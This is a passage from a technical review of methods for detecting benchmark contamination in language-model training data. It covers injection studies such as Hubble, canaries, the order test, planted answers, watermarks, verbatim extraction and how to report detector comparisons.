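Published training data show which texts a model was trained on, but not how it would have behaved without them. The *Hubble* models allow that comparison. Wei and colleagues pre-trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. Both models in a pair were trained the same way, except that one model's data also contained inserted texts, including items from several benchmarks. The researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

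They also searched the original training data for the inserted texts and removed 7,540 matching documents. The label "0 copies" is therefore more reliable than the "unseen" label in most fine-tuning studies, which cannot rule out earlier exposure. The inserted texts made up only 0.016% of the larger training set and did not worsen the models' performance on general tests.

Knowing the number of copies helps explain a detector's overall accuracy. On the larger model, Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.74 for MMLU items when the researchers pooled all the inserted ones. Its accuracy rises steeply with the number of copies, so a different mix of copy counts would have made this figure much higher or lower.

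As in Bordt and colleagues' experiments, the same number of copies had less effect when the model was trained on more other text. In a separate set of smaller models, texts inserted only in the first quarter of training had left no measurable trace by the end, while those inserted only in the last quarter were memorised more strongly than texts spread throughout.

The *Hubble* models, like most models in injection studies, are far smaller than current closed models, and the items appear only as exact copies in the training data of the main *Hubble* models.

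### Spiking the training data

In their 2026 paper on spiking, Wei and colleagues propose that developers do something similar with the models they release. A developer would insert some benchmark items into the training data a known number of times and keep others out. These items would calibrate a detector on that model, and the detector could then correct scores on benchmarks that leaked by accident.

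Suppose a developer inserts 100 items in a model's training data and holds out another 100. After training, the detector gives high scores to 80 of the inserted items and 20 of the held-out ones. In this set, an item with a high score has an 80% chance of being contaminated, and one with a low score has a 20% chance. Wei and colleagues apply the same principle, but use a smooth curve with two parameters (Platt scaling) to turn scores into probabilities.

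Suppose 50 of the 100 items in another benchmark have leaked. The model answers all the leaked items correctly and 40% of the clean ones. Without the leak, it would have scored 40% on the whole benchmark.

| Detector score | Leaked items | Clean items | Estimated chance of contamination | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 10 | 80% | 44 of 50 |
| Low | 10 | 40 | 20% | 26 of 50 |

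The raw score is 70%. The simpler correction weights each item by its estimated chance of being clean:

(0.2 × 44 + 0.8 × 26) / (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 50) = 29.6 / 50 = 59.2%

A combined correction also uses an estimate of how the model would have done on each item without contamination, based on how difficult another model finds it. It relies on this estimate for items that are probably contaminated and on the actual answers for the rest. If the estimate is 40% for every item, the calculation is:

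- high scores: 0.8 × 50 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 44 = 24.8
- low scores: 0.2 × 50 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 26 = 24.8
- corrected score: (24.8 + 24.8) / 100 = 49.6%

Both corrections help, but neither reaches 40%. Within each group, correct answers are more likely to come from leaked items, and the weights do not adjust for this.

The probabilities also depend on how common contamination is. If only 10 of the 100 items had leaked, 8 leaked items and 18 clean ones would score high, so a high score would mean a 31% chance of contamination instead of 80%. The calibration items also provide the detector's true and false positive rates on this model. Rogan and Gladen's formula uses those rates to recover the correct share of leaked items from the 26% that score high: (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 10%. But the true positive rate depends heavily on the number of copies in the training data, so this works only if the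 leaked items occurred there about as often as the inserted ones.

Wei and colleagues tested the corrections on the larger *Hubble* model, using the other model in the pair to show the uncontaminated score. They assembled many test sets, each with 500 items, 30% of them contaminated. The table gives the results for MMLU, with typical errors in percentage points.

| | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
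|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of Min-K%++ | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Error without correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| Error with the simpler correction | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Error with the combined correction | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

At one copy, the detector was close to chance and the corrections did not help, but contamination had barely raised the score anyway. The AUC of 0.79 at 16 copies is well below the 0.94 in the original *Hubble* study, although both studies used the same model and detector. They probably differed in how they selected or presented the items, so a detector's measured accuracy can vary even with perfect labels.

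The corrections worked less well when contamination was not random. When the heavily repeated items were all difficult, the combined method reduced the error only from 29.2 to 15.4 points. When they were all easy, the model would have answered nearly all of them correctly anyway, and correcting the score increased the error from 0.5 to 11.2 points.

The researchers also used these labels to check the score-gap method of Singh and colleagues, with Min-K%++ in place of text overlap. The method generally marked about 60% of items as contaminated, twice the true share.

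Ten items were enough to calibrate the detector for the simpler correction, but estimating how the model would have done without contamination took several hundred. A detector calibrated on inserted Wikipedia passages also worked on heavily contaminated MMLU items, reducing the error from 13.1 to 5.5 points, but at 16 copies or fewer it made the MMLU estimate slightly worse.

### What a developer would have to publish

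Only the developer of a closed model can spike its training data, though outsiders could choose the items and decide at random which to insert. Wei and colleagues describe releasing the spiked data as a compromise that would let outsiders run many more analyses than black-box access allows. They also point out that the developers of Apertus, an open model, have already inserted marked texts to study memorisation.

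To let outsiders measure a detector's error rates, a developer would need to publish:

- the inserted and held-out items, and how it chose between them at random
- the number of copies of each item, their exact format, and when in training the model saw them
- the results of a search for other copies and near-copies, with the matching rule
- the released model versions that trained on the items, and what further training each one had
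- token probabilities for all the items, if outsiders are to test gray-box detectors.

As in a fine-tuning test, the items should be new. Some should appear only once, and some should go into post-training.

Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer followed the plan and did not treat the chosen items specially. An independent organisation could reduce this risk by choosing the items and publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the full list before training, so that nobody could change the list afterwards. It would have to keep the held-out items secret until training ended. Once the list is public, other developers may collect it, so each new model would need a new set.

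A developer could also provide some labels without inserting anything, by searching its existing training data for benchmark items and publishing the result for each one. Those labels would cover real exposure, including near-copies. But the items would not be split randomly into seen and unseen, so a tester would have to check whether the two groups differ in other ways.

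## Tests whose false positive rate is known without labels

A developer can create contamination labels by randomly choosing which items to put into its training data. Benchmark publishers can also randomize parts of a benchmark, such as the order of its questions or a few planted answers. They can then calculate how often a test would wrongly flag a clean model, without knowing what any model trained on.

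### Why the false positive rate is usually unknown

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) consider an author who wants to convince a judge that a developer trained a model on the author's work. The author has to show that the detector would rarely flag the work if the developer had not trained on it.

To define this exactly, they imagine that the developer has collected a dataset containing a text x and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete x before training. The detector's false positive rate is then:

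FPR = probability that the detector flags x, given that the model trained on the dataset without x

Estimating this rate directly requires training many copies of the model without x. Outsiders cannot train even one copy of a closed model, because they lack the data and the training method and could not afford the training.

Researchers usually estimate a detector's false positive rate by measuring how often it flags other texts that the model has not seen. Zhang and colleagues use an invented example to show that this estimate can be very different from the real rate for x, the text being tested. Suppose that half of all training runs without x happen to produce a model that predicts x perfectly, while every run produces a model that predicts other unseen texts badly. A detector that flags well-predicted texts never flags the other texts, so its measured false positive rate is 0%, but its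 real rate for x is 50%.

They also object to comparison texts chosen by date, because of the distribution shift described earlier. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cut-off reduces the shift, but the result is not evidence about older material.

Comparing a published text with unpublished alternatives can produce false positives, because publication changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about him. A detector that compared the two names could flag the books as training data even if the developer had removed every excerpt from the training set.

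Detectors may still work on closed models, but nobody can verify their false positive rate on a particular one, and measuring a low rate on Pythia establishes it only for Pythia. An auditor who wants a rough indication may accept this uncertainty, but someone making a public accusation should not.

### How a random choice replaces retraining

Zhang and colleagues make an exception for data that its creator drew at random. The simplest case is a canary, a meaningless string hidden in the published data. A test with a canary could work like this:

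1. Before releasing a benchmark, the creator generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the file.
2. After a developer releases a model, an auditor ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability the model gives them.
3. The auditor flags the model if the hidden string is in the top ten.

Suppose the model never saw the benchmark. It may still find some strings much more probable than others, but its ranking cannot depend on which string the creator picked. Only ten strings can be in the top ten, and the creator had a 10 in 1,000 chance of picking one of them. The false positive rate is therefore at most 1%. In general, with N strings and a cut-off at rank k:

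FPR ≤ k / N

This bound holds for any clean model, however its developer trained it, so nobody has to train another clean model. The probability comes from the creator's draw, which the creator controls, and not from the training run.

The draw must be uniform, and its result must not affect other text the model might train on. A random string in a page's hidden code should meet the second condition, but a character's name does not. The auditor must also fix k before seeing the ranking. To convince others, the creator needs proof that they picked the string before the model existed, such as a dated cryptographic fingerprint.

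Ranking the strings requires token probabilities, but an auditor with only text output can still check whether the model ever writes the canary. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses a canary of 28 characters with 16 possible values each. The chance of random text matching it at a given position is 1/16²⁸, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁴. A match therefore means that text from the benchmark reached the model, either in training or in the prompt. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that the model never saw the benchmark, because reworded questions do not carry the canary and a developer can delete it but keep the questions.

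### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) applies similar reasoning to the order of a benchmark's questions. If the order is arbitrary, a clean model should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones. A model that trained on the file may do so because it has learned which question follows which.

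The auditor calculates the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for m random shuffles:

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

The published order and 99 shuffles make 100 orders in all. If the model gives the published order the highest probability, p = (0 + 1) / 100 = 0.01. If four shuffles have a higher probability, p = (4 + 1) / 100 = 0.05. For a clean model, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it comes first 1% of the time.

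With m shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(m + 1), so a p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a faster version of the test. It divides the file into blocks, for example 50 blocks of 20 questions, and shuffles the questions within each block. It then measures how much more probable each block is under the model in its published order than in an average shuffle. A t-test checks whether the average difference is above zero. This version can produce tiny p-values with few shuffles, but its false positive rate only approximately matches the chosen significance level.

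Both versions have three requirements.

"Black box" in the paper's title means that the auditor needs neither the weights nor the training data. But the auditor does need the model's token probabilities for a text they supply, which is gray-box access. Opoku and Banahene recommend the order test to anyone who wants a positive finding from a black box, but this advice is useful only if the API returns those probabilities.

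**An arbitrary order.** Even a clean model can assign a higher probability to the published order if the questions are numbered or duplicates appear next to each other. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files have such a problem. They excluded the files on which the test flagged either GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or BioMedLM, which trained only on medical papers. They no longer regard the results for the remaining files as proof. A similar problem could explain why Samuel and colleagues got a p-value of 0.00 for Big Bench Hard before they had injected any contamination. The benchmark combines 27 tasks, and a question is easier to predict when it follows another of the same kind. Benchmark creators can prevent this problem by shuffling their questions before release and saying that they did.

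The test relies on the model seeing the questions in the same order in training. If the developer shuffles them, or the model sees them on separate web pages, there is no order to learn and the test will probably miss the contamination. The false positive rate stays the same.

To find out how many copies the test needs, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets of 500 to about 1,500 questions.

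| Copies in the training data | Test sets | p-values, whole-file shuffles | p-values, block version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10, 0.49, 0.54 | 0.16, 0.48, 0.46 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.01 for each | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | 0.01 for each | too small to calculate |

In a second experiment with one to seven copies of each test set, the test could not reliably detect a single copy. It detected some of the test sets at two and four copies, and the paper puts the detection threshold at about four.

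Oren and colleagues also tested four public models on up to eight benchmarks each. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on the easier part of ARC, but they advise caution because 31 tests on clean models would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time. A known false positive rate applies to one test, so an auditor who runs many must correct for the number. From the other results, they infer that the models had probably not seen most of the test sets more than two to ten times. This inference relies on their own small model, and the test might require more copies to detect contamination in a model trained on far more text.

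### Planted answers

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a marker that can be detected from a model's answers alone. Before releasing a multiple-choice benchmark, its creator adds a distinctive phrase to some questions, such as an instruction to trust your intuition. The creator then draws one option at random, say C, and lists it as the correct answer to every question with that phrase. A model that trains on the file may learn to answer C whenever it sees the phrase.

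The creator does this with B different phrases and draws an option for each one independently. To test a model, the auditor finds its most common answer to the questions with each phrase and counts how many of these answers match the planted ones. A clean model may have strong habits, such as answering A whenever it is unsure. But if there are K options, the creator had only a 1/K chance of drawing A for any one phrase. The chance that a clean model matches at least t phrases is therefore:

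P(at least t matches) = sum over i from t to B of C(B, i) × (1/K)ⁱ × (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ

C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases from B. With eight phrases and ten options, the chance of at least seven matches is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or 0.000073%.

Cheng and colleagues replaced a tenth of each of three datasets with marked items and fine-tuned five models on each dataset for one epoch. The table gives the weakest result among the contaminated models.

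| Dataset | Options | Phrases | Fewest matches | False positive rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU | 10 | 8 | 7 | 0.000073% |
| Big Bench Hard | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0.000017% |
| Alpaca, open-ended instructions | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.127% |

For Alpaca, the planted answer was an opening phrase, such as thanking the user for the question. With eight phrases, no clean model matched more than one on any dataset. With a single phrase, two of the five clean models matched it on MMLU-Pro, so matching one phrase is not enough to show contamination.

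Adding phrases does not always help. On Alpaca, the contaminated Llama 2 matched four phrases out of six and four out of eight, which raises the false positive rate from 0.127% to 0.502%. (The paper prints 5.02%, which does not match its own formula.) A creator has to choose the number of phrases before release and cannot pick the best result afterwards.

The method also cannot detect a model that trained on the questions without the answer key, because that model would not have learned to connect the phrase with the option. The published answer key contains deliberate errors, so whoever calculates the scores must leave out the marked questions without revealing which they are.

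### Watermarks

A watermark spreads the random choice across the wording of the whole benchmark. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), a secret random key marks part of a language model's vocabulary as "green", and the model favours green tokens when it rewords each question. In one example, 73% of the tokens are green. A model trained on the reworded questions should predict green tokens more often than expected by chance.

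Checking those predictions requires more than text output, as does the method in *STAMP Your Content* (2025). STAMP publishes one rewording of the benchmark, keeps others private and tests whether the published one is more predictable to the model. The green-token test missed contamination that STAMP detected when the training data contained four copies of each question and the watermark was moderately strong. However, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) found in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* that STAMP could flag clean models more often than its stated rate. Even a test with a theoretical guarantee should therefore be run on some clean models.

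Huang and colleagues designed a watermark that an auditor can detect from text output alone. They randomly choose 250 pairs of fairly common words, such as "primarily" and "occurs", as a secret key. GPT-5 then edits the questions so that the two words in a pair appear in the same question more often, while changing the meaning as little as possible. To test a model, the auditor asks it 20,000 times to write a question and measures which word pairs occur together unusually often.

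A clean model's output does not depend on which pairs are in the key. Suppose 10% of all possible pairs occur together unusually often in that output. A random key of 250 pairs should then include about 25 of them. If the real key includes 45, the p-value is the probability that a randomly drawn key would include at least 45, which is less than one in 1,000. Huang and colleagues tried 1,000 random keys on each of two clean models, and the false positive rate was generally at or below its intended level.

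They then fine-tuned four models on three watermarked benchmarks, using five keys for each combination. At a false positive rate of 5%, they detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs. The watermark from *Leave No TRACE* (2025), which also works through text output, was detected in 36 runs, and a text-only version of the green-token test succeeded in 10.

The next table shows the median p-values when watermarked questions from ARC were mixed with paper abstracts. Lower values mean easier detection.

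| Model | Watermarked text only | 3.3% of tokens | 1.6% of tokens | 0.7% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

The larger models retained a detectable trace even at 0.7%. But that is about 50,000 times the share that one copy of MATH would have in 10 trillion tokens, and Huang and colleagues have not tested the method at pre-training scale. The editing also appears to change some answers. A language model judged that 96% of the edited MMLU questions kept the same answer, so a creator would need to check the rest.

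*Leave No TRACE* reports that none of 12 clean combinations of model and dataset gave a p-value below 0.05. By itself, this is weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because a test with a 5% rate would give the same result 54% of the time, so the argument for a low rate has to rely on the random key.

Another option is to plant invented facts. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025), researchers trained OLMo-7B further on text containing such facts and fine-tuned it to answer trivia questions. They then asked it about the invented facts and compared its accuracy with chance. This method suits a collection of articles better than a benchmark, where false statements could spoil the questions.

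### Why word-for-word reproduction is strong evidence

Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction, in which a model reproduces a long passage of the suspect text. This test involves no random choice, so its false positive rate is only an estimate. If the auditor tries P prompts and there are U equally plausible continuations, the rate is roughly P/U. With ten prompts and a million continuations, that is one in 100,000.

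Nobody can count the plausible continuations of a real text, and they are never equally likely. Still, the formula explains why a convincing case needs long, unusual output and few prompts, and why the prompts must not contain the answer. OpenAI had a second judge model check prompts for leaked answers in its SWE-bench Verified study.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the length of the required continuation matters. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. It produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of passages from after its cut-off, so about a quarter of the successes on the training passages could be good guesses. When they required 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74% of the training passages and on only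 one of the 5,000 newer ones, which turned out to have been in the training data. The newer passages may have been harder to guess, so the share of lucky guesses among the 10-token successes could be higher.

The same applies to benchmark questions. Anand found exact completions of recent AIME problems when the prompt contained 80% of the text, but none at 40% or 60%. Anand suggests withholding at least 15 words and giving the same question to models from other families. If they all complete it, the ending was probably predictable.

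A model can also reproduce a long passage exactly because it was trained on a near-copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed from a training set the sequences a model could complete, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When they removed partial matches as well, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the remaining completions came from near-copies, shorter overlaps or simple patterns such as counting. Reproduction is therefore strong evidence that the model was trained on the text or a close variant, but it does not identify the source.

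WinoGrande is one of the benchmarks that need extra care, because it consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model that knows one sentence can easily produce the other. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that four models each reproduced 12.6 to 14.4% of the WinoGrande test set, including two that reproduced almost nothing from other benchmarks.

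### Silent results and missing power

All these tests limit how often they flag a clean model, but not how often they miss a contaminated one. If such a test flags 20 of 100 model–benchmark pairs, it may have caught every contaminated pair, or all 100 may be contaminated, in which case it missed 80.

A negative result does not show that a benchmark is uncontaminated. The order test can miss a whole benchmark that appeared once in a model's training data, and a model can stop reproducing benchmark text after further training. Anand cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem's text, exactly completed 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a selection from MATH. A model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it completed only 2.6%, although it may still benefit from the earlier exposure.

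Measuring how much contamination such a test misses requires models known to be contaminated. Huang and colleagues could report 58 detections against 36 only because they had fine-tuned the models themselves. Results from fine-tuning may not apply to pre-training. If two tests with negligible false positive rates are run on the same closed models, the one with more flags has caught more contamination in those models, but the comparison doesn't show how much both missed. Two planted markers can be compared this way only if the benchmark contained both from the start.

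Flags from these tests can still serve as proxy labels for contamination, though unflagged cases can't be treated as clean. A model that reveals a planted marker almost certainly trained on the marked benchmark, so another detector should flag it too. But flagged cases, like the memorised books in BookMIA, are the easiest to detect, so a true positive rate measured on them will probably be too high.

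A benchmark's creator cannot add a marker to copies that are already public. *Excess Separability* notes that ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have no canary. A creator could release a marked edition of MMLU, but the marker would reveal only training on that edition, and unmarked copies of the old one would stay online. For these benchmarks, auditors have to rely on reproduction and, if the published order is arbitrary and token probabilities are available, on the order test.

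For new benchmarks, *Excess Separability* recommends including a canary and holding back a random share of the questions. The held-back questions would give auditors a matched control that is very hard to construct later, as long as the creator keeps them out of every future training set.

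## How to run and report a comparison of detectors

Most benchmarks in use have neither a random marker nor held-back questions, so anyone comparing detectors has to combine several imperfect kinds of label. The steps below are in the order a tester should take them, because most of the choices are hard to make honestly after seeing the results.

### Define the label and the unit

The tester should first write down whether "contaminated" means exposure, memorisation or score inflation, which matching rule applies, and whether a label covers an item, a split or a whole benchmark. Otherwise, the same result can count as an error or a success.

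The unit also determines how many independent cases there are. Shihab and colleagues count all rewordings, near-copies and repeated answers from one source item as a single case. A tester who samples ten answers to each of 100 questions therefore has 100 cases. Counting the 1,000 answers as separate cases could make the error margins about a third as wide as they should be.

The definition is too vague if two people who apply it to the same training data label the same items differently.

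### Use labels with different faults

Every source of proxy labels has a fault that could make a detector look better or worse than it is. Injection gives exact labels, but the exposure is usually heavier and more recent than in real training. Published training data include real exposure, but near-copies can make the "unseen" labels wrong. If a detector does well on both, neither fault can easily explain its success. Two datasets labeled by release date share a fault, so the second adds little evidence.

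*CheckMIABench* uses another source, a version of an open model saved partway through training. The texts it had already trained on are the seen items, and those scheduled for later are the unseen ones. The developers had shuffled the texts before training, so the two groups come from the same distribution. The test is hard because the model has seen most of the seen texts only once. None of six detectors had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any of five sizes of Pythia. Adding an easier case with injected texts would show whether such a detector also fails when exposure is stronger.

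The tester should report results for each source separately, since an average across sources would depend on how many cases came from each. If the detectors rank differently on different sources, the tester should find out why before recommending one.

### Check the items without the model

Before running any detector, the tester should check that a text-only classifier cannot separate the seen items from the unseen ones, since a detector could exploit the same differences. The classifier's result needs an error margin. *CheckMIABench* tested four kinds of text-only classifier on 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts and got AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505, each with a standard error of about 0.013. Shihab and colleagues accept a dataset only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the classifier's AUC is at most 0.55. Three of the 12 datasets in their largest experiment failed this test, even though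 each was a random split of a single collection. A small dataset can fail by chance, and adding items would narrow the interval.

Injection studies need a second check, because fine-tuning can change the scores of items that the model never trained on. Shihab and colleagues compare the scores of unseen items in the clean and contaminated runs. They reject a case if the two cumulative distributions differ by 0.15 or more at any point.

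### Freeze every choice before the final test

A tester who tries many settings and reports the best one will overstate the detector's accuracy. Shihab and colleagues avoid this by dividing the labeled items into three parts. They use one to choose the detector's settings, a second to estimate how well it works and how many items the test needs, and the third only for the final test. Any threshold must also be chosen using the first two parts, and near-copies of an item must stay in the same part.

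Zarzecki and colleagues raised the cut-off for one method's p-values from 0.05 to 0.1, partly because the p-values for seen datasets were high. This did not affect the method's results on the Pile, where no p-value fell between the two cut-offs. But one seen split had a p-value of 0.116, so the method would have detected it with a cut-off of 0.12.

Sometimes a frozen setting turns out to be faulty. Opoku and Banahene limited answers to 320 tokens, which cut off 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to GSM8K questions. They announced a new limit of 768 tokens before the rerun, in which the model's score on the published questions rose from 71% to 93%. They reported both sets of results, so readers can see that the change did not alter the conclusion.

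The plan should also state how many comparisons will be run and how to correct for them. Opoku and Banahene tested ten model–benchmark pairs with PaCoST, a detector that compares a model's confidence on original and reworded questions. It flagged one pair, with a p-value of 0.017. With ten tests, a standard correction requires a p-value below 0.005, so this flag could easily be due to chance.

### Work out how many items the test needs

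Shihab and colleagues' formula for the smallest detectable share also gives the number of items a test needs. It uses the detector's efficacy, e, which is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose a model has seen a share α of a benchmark's m items. The benchmark's average score is then αe standard deviations higher than it would be if the benchmark were clean. The average also varies by chance, with a standard error of 1/√m standard deviations. A test with a 5% false positive rate flags the benchmark when its average is more than 1.645 standard errors above the clean average. To pass this threshold 80% of the time, the true increase has to be another 0.841 standard errors higher:

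αe ≈ (1.645 + 0.841) / √m

m ≈ (2.486 / (αe))²

With an efficacy of 0.5 and 10% of the items seen, the test needs (2.486 / 0.05)², or about 2,470 items. GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions, so the same detector cannot reliably detect contamination there if the model has seen less than about 14% of them.

An efficacy of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64 if both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. Such a detector would catch about 3% of seen items at a false positive rate of 1%. It would be nearly useless for classifying single questions, but it could usually detect that a model had seen a fifth of GSM8K.

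This calculation assumes that the tester knows the clean average exactly. In practice, the tester estimates it from n₀ unseen controls, which adds uncertainty. Shihab and colleagues allow for this by replacing m with a smaller effective number:

effective m = 1 / (1/m + 1/n₀)

With 250 controls, the effective number cannot exceed 250, however large the benchmark is. The table applies the formula to all 1,319 GSM8K test questions.

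| Efficacy | Smallest detectable share, clean average known exactly | Smallest detectable share, 250 unseen controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | not detectable even at 100% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 34% |
| 1 | 7% | 17% |

An auditor of a closed model usually doesn't know how effective the detector is, but can still publish a table like this beside a negative result. Readers can then see how effective the detector would have to be for the result to be meaningful evidence against contamination.

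The formula gives too few items for small tests. In Shihab and colleagues' nine valid cases, it gave 14 to 72 items, and the power was between 1% and 74% instead of 80%. In a typical case, reaching 80% power took about 1.7 times as many items as the formula gave. The averages of so few scores may not follow a normal distribution, and the significance test was stricter than its nominal 5%. Shihab and colleagues did not separate the effects of these two causes.

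A tester can choose the sample size by simulating the test. The tester repeatedly draws samples of a given size, such as 40, from some of the labeled items, with a chosen share of seen items in each sample. The tester then runs the real significance test on every sample to estimate its power, which is how often it detects the contamination. The tester increases the sample size until a cautious estimate of the power reaches 80%, then confirms that size on labeled items that weren't used to choose it.

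The simulation gave a usable sample size in eight of the nine cases, with power between 78.5% and 92%. In the ninth, no sample size met the target. The formula had given a sample size of 22 for that case, which had a power of 1%. The simulation needs both seen and unseen items, so a tester can run it on an open model but usually not on a closed one.

### Report detections at a low false positive rate

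A comparison should fix one low false positive rate in advance and report every detector's true positive rate at that rate, with the AUC as a secondary result. The choice of rate matters even when a detector has a high AUC. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and their detector, which had an AUC of 0.98, caught 66.3% of the fine-tuning texts at a false positive rate of 1% but only 14.0% at 0.1%.

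Both rates need confidence intervals. If a detector flags one of 100 unseen items, its real false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5.4%. If it flags 10 of 1,000, the range is about 0.5% to 1.8%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The tester should run all the detectors on the same items and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between them. A simple way to do this is to resample the items many times and recalculate the difference each time. If the interval includes zero, the study has not shown which detector is better.

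The report should also include every planned result, not just the best one. In *CheckMIABench*, the highest of 30 results came from a detector called MoPe on the smallest model. It caught 2.5% of seen texts at a false positive rate of 1%, or 2.5 times the rate expected from guessing. On the next size up, MoPe caught 1.5%, and its AUC was below 0.5 on both models.

### Run the detector on the closed model beside unseen controls

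Error rates from open models may not apply to the closed model, so the tester also needs to measure the false positive rate on the closed model. This requires new questions in the benchmark's style, first published after the model's release. The tester should send them through the same API as the benchmark's questions, with the same prompts and settings, and ideally mix the two sets in random order.

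The tester should first check that the model does what the detector requires. Lau and colleagues encountered Claude models that responded as a chat assistant instead.

Anand ran a completion test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose training data are undisclosed. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed 8.8% of MATH-500 problems exactly but none of the 60 recent AIME problems used as controls. With so few controls, the real false positive rate on such problems could still be as high as 6%. Even newly published problems may not be entirely new, since Anand notes that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest.

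The controls also have to be as easy to guess as the benchmark's questions. Under a looser rule that accepted near-matches, the same model "completed" 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most 8 words missing but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. If the controls had longer endings than the benchmark, a clean model could appear contaminated.

Anand therefore also compared each completion with those from other model families. An item counted only if the other models' completions were typically far from the original. This reduced the share of items flagged from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3. The comparison removes many predictable endings, but also removes real detections when the other models have seen the same item.

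If the detector flags the controls nearly as often as the benchmark, the tester has no evidence of contamination, even if the detector did very well on open models.

### State what carries over

The evidence on whether detectors work on new models is mixed. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) trained a detector only on transformers, the standard architecture for language models. The detector also worked on three other architectures without further training, and it reached an AUC of 0.865 on computer code after training only on ordinary text. But the method is for fine-tuned models, so the results do not show that it can detect exposure during pre-training.

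*FiMMIA* (2025) tested a trained detector on models that process both images and text. One version, trained using a Qwen model, had an AUC of 0.96 on that model and 0.86 to 0.90 on three others, but only 0.66 on a Gemma model. Someone who had tested it on only the first four models would have expected a much higher AUC on Gemma.

A comparison should name the models, kinds of text and forms of exposure on which each detector worked. The ranking of detectors may carry over to similar models and exposure, but the tester should not assume that the threshold or the error rates do. The exception is the false positive rate of a test based on a random draw, which holds for any clean model. For other detectors, the false positive rate measured on the closed model with new questions is the best available estimate for similar questions. The true positive rate on that model remains unknown.

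### Report an interval instead of a verdict

Calling a model "contaminated" or "clean" leaves out how large the effect could be. Ideally, an auditor would report an interval for the share of items the model had seen. Shihab and colleagues derived a lower limit for this share that assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, but with 512 items the limit was always zero. To confirm that a model had seen 10 to 20% of a benchmark, they would have needed between about 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group.

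Opoku and Banahene's method, CleanScore, gives an interval for a different quantity, the advantage a model gets from a benchmark's published wording. It requires only knowing whether each answer is right, so it can work with black-box access.

For each sampled question, the auditor writes two new versions with the same numbers and the same answer. The question's gap is the model's score on the original (1 or 0) minus its average score on the new versions. If the model gets the original and only one of the new versions right, the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The public-form gap is the average of these gaps over all the sampled questions.

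This gap may have nothing to do with training, since the new versions may simply be harder:

public-form gap = effect of exposure + ordinary effect of rewording

To estimate the ordinary effect of rewording, the auditor writes a control bank of new questions and keeps it private. Each question has a first version, which serves as the original, and two rewordings. The model cannot have seen any of them, so the gap between the original and the rewordings comes only from rewording and chance.

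The ordinary effect could still be different for the benchmark. The auditor therefore assumes a largest possible difference, called the transport radius, and widens the interval by that amount at both ends:

- lower end = lowest public-form gap − highest control gap − radius
- upper end = highest public-form gap − lowest control gap + radius

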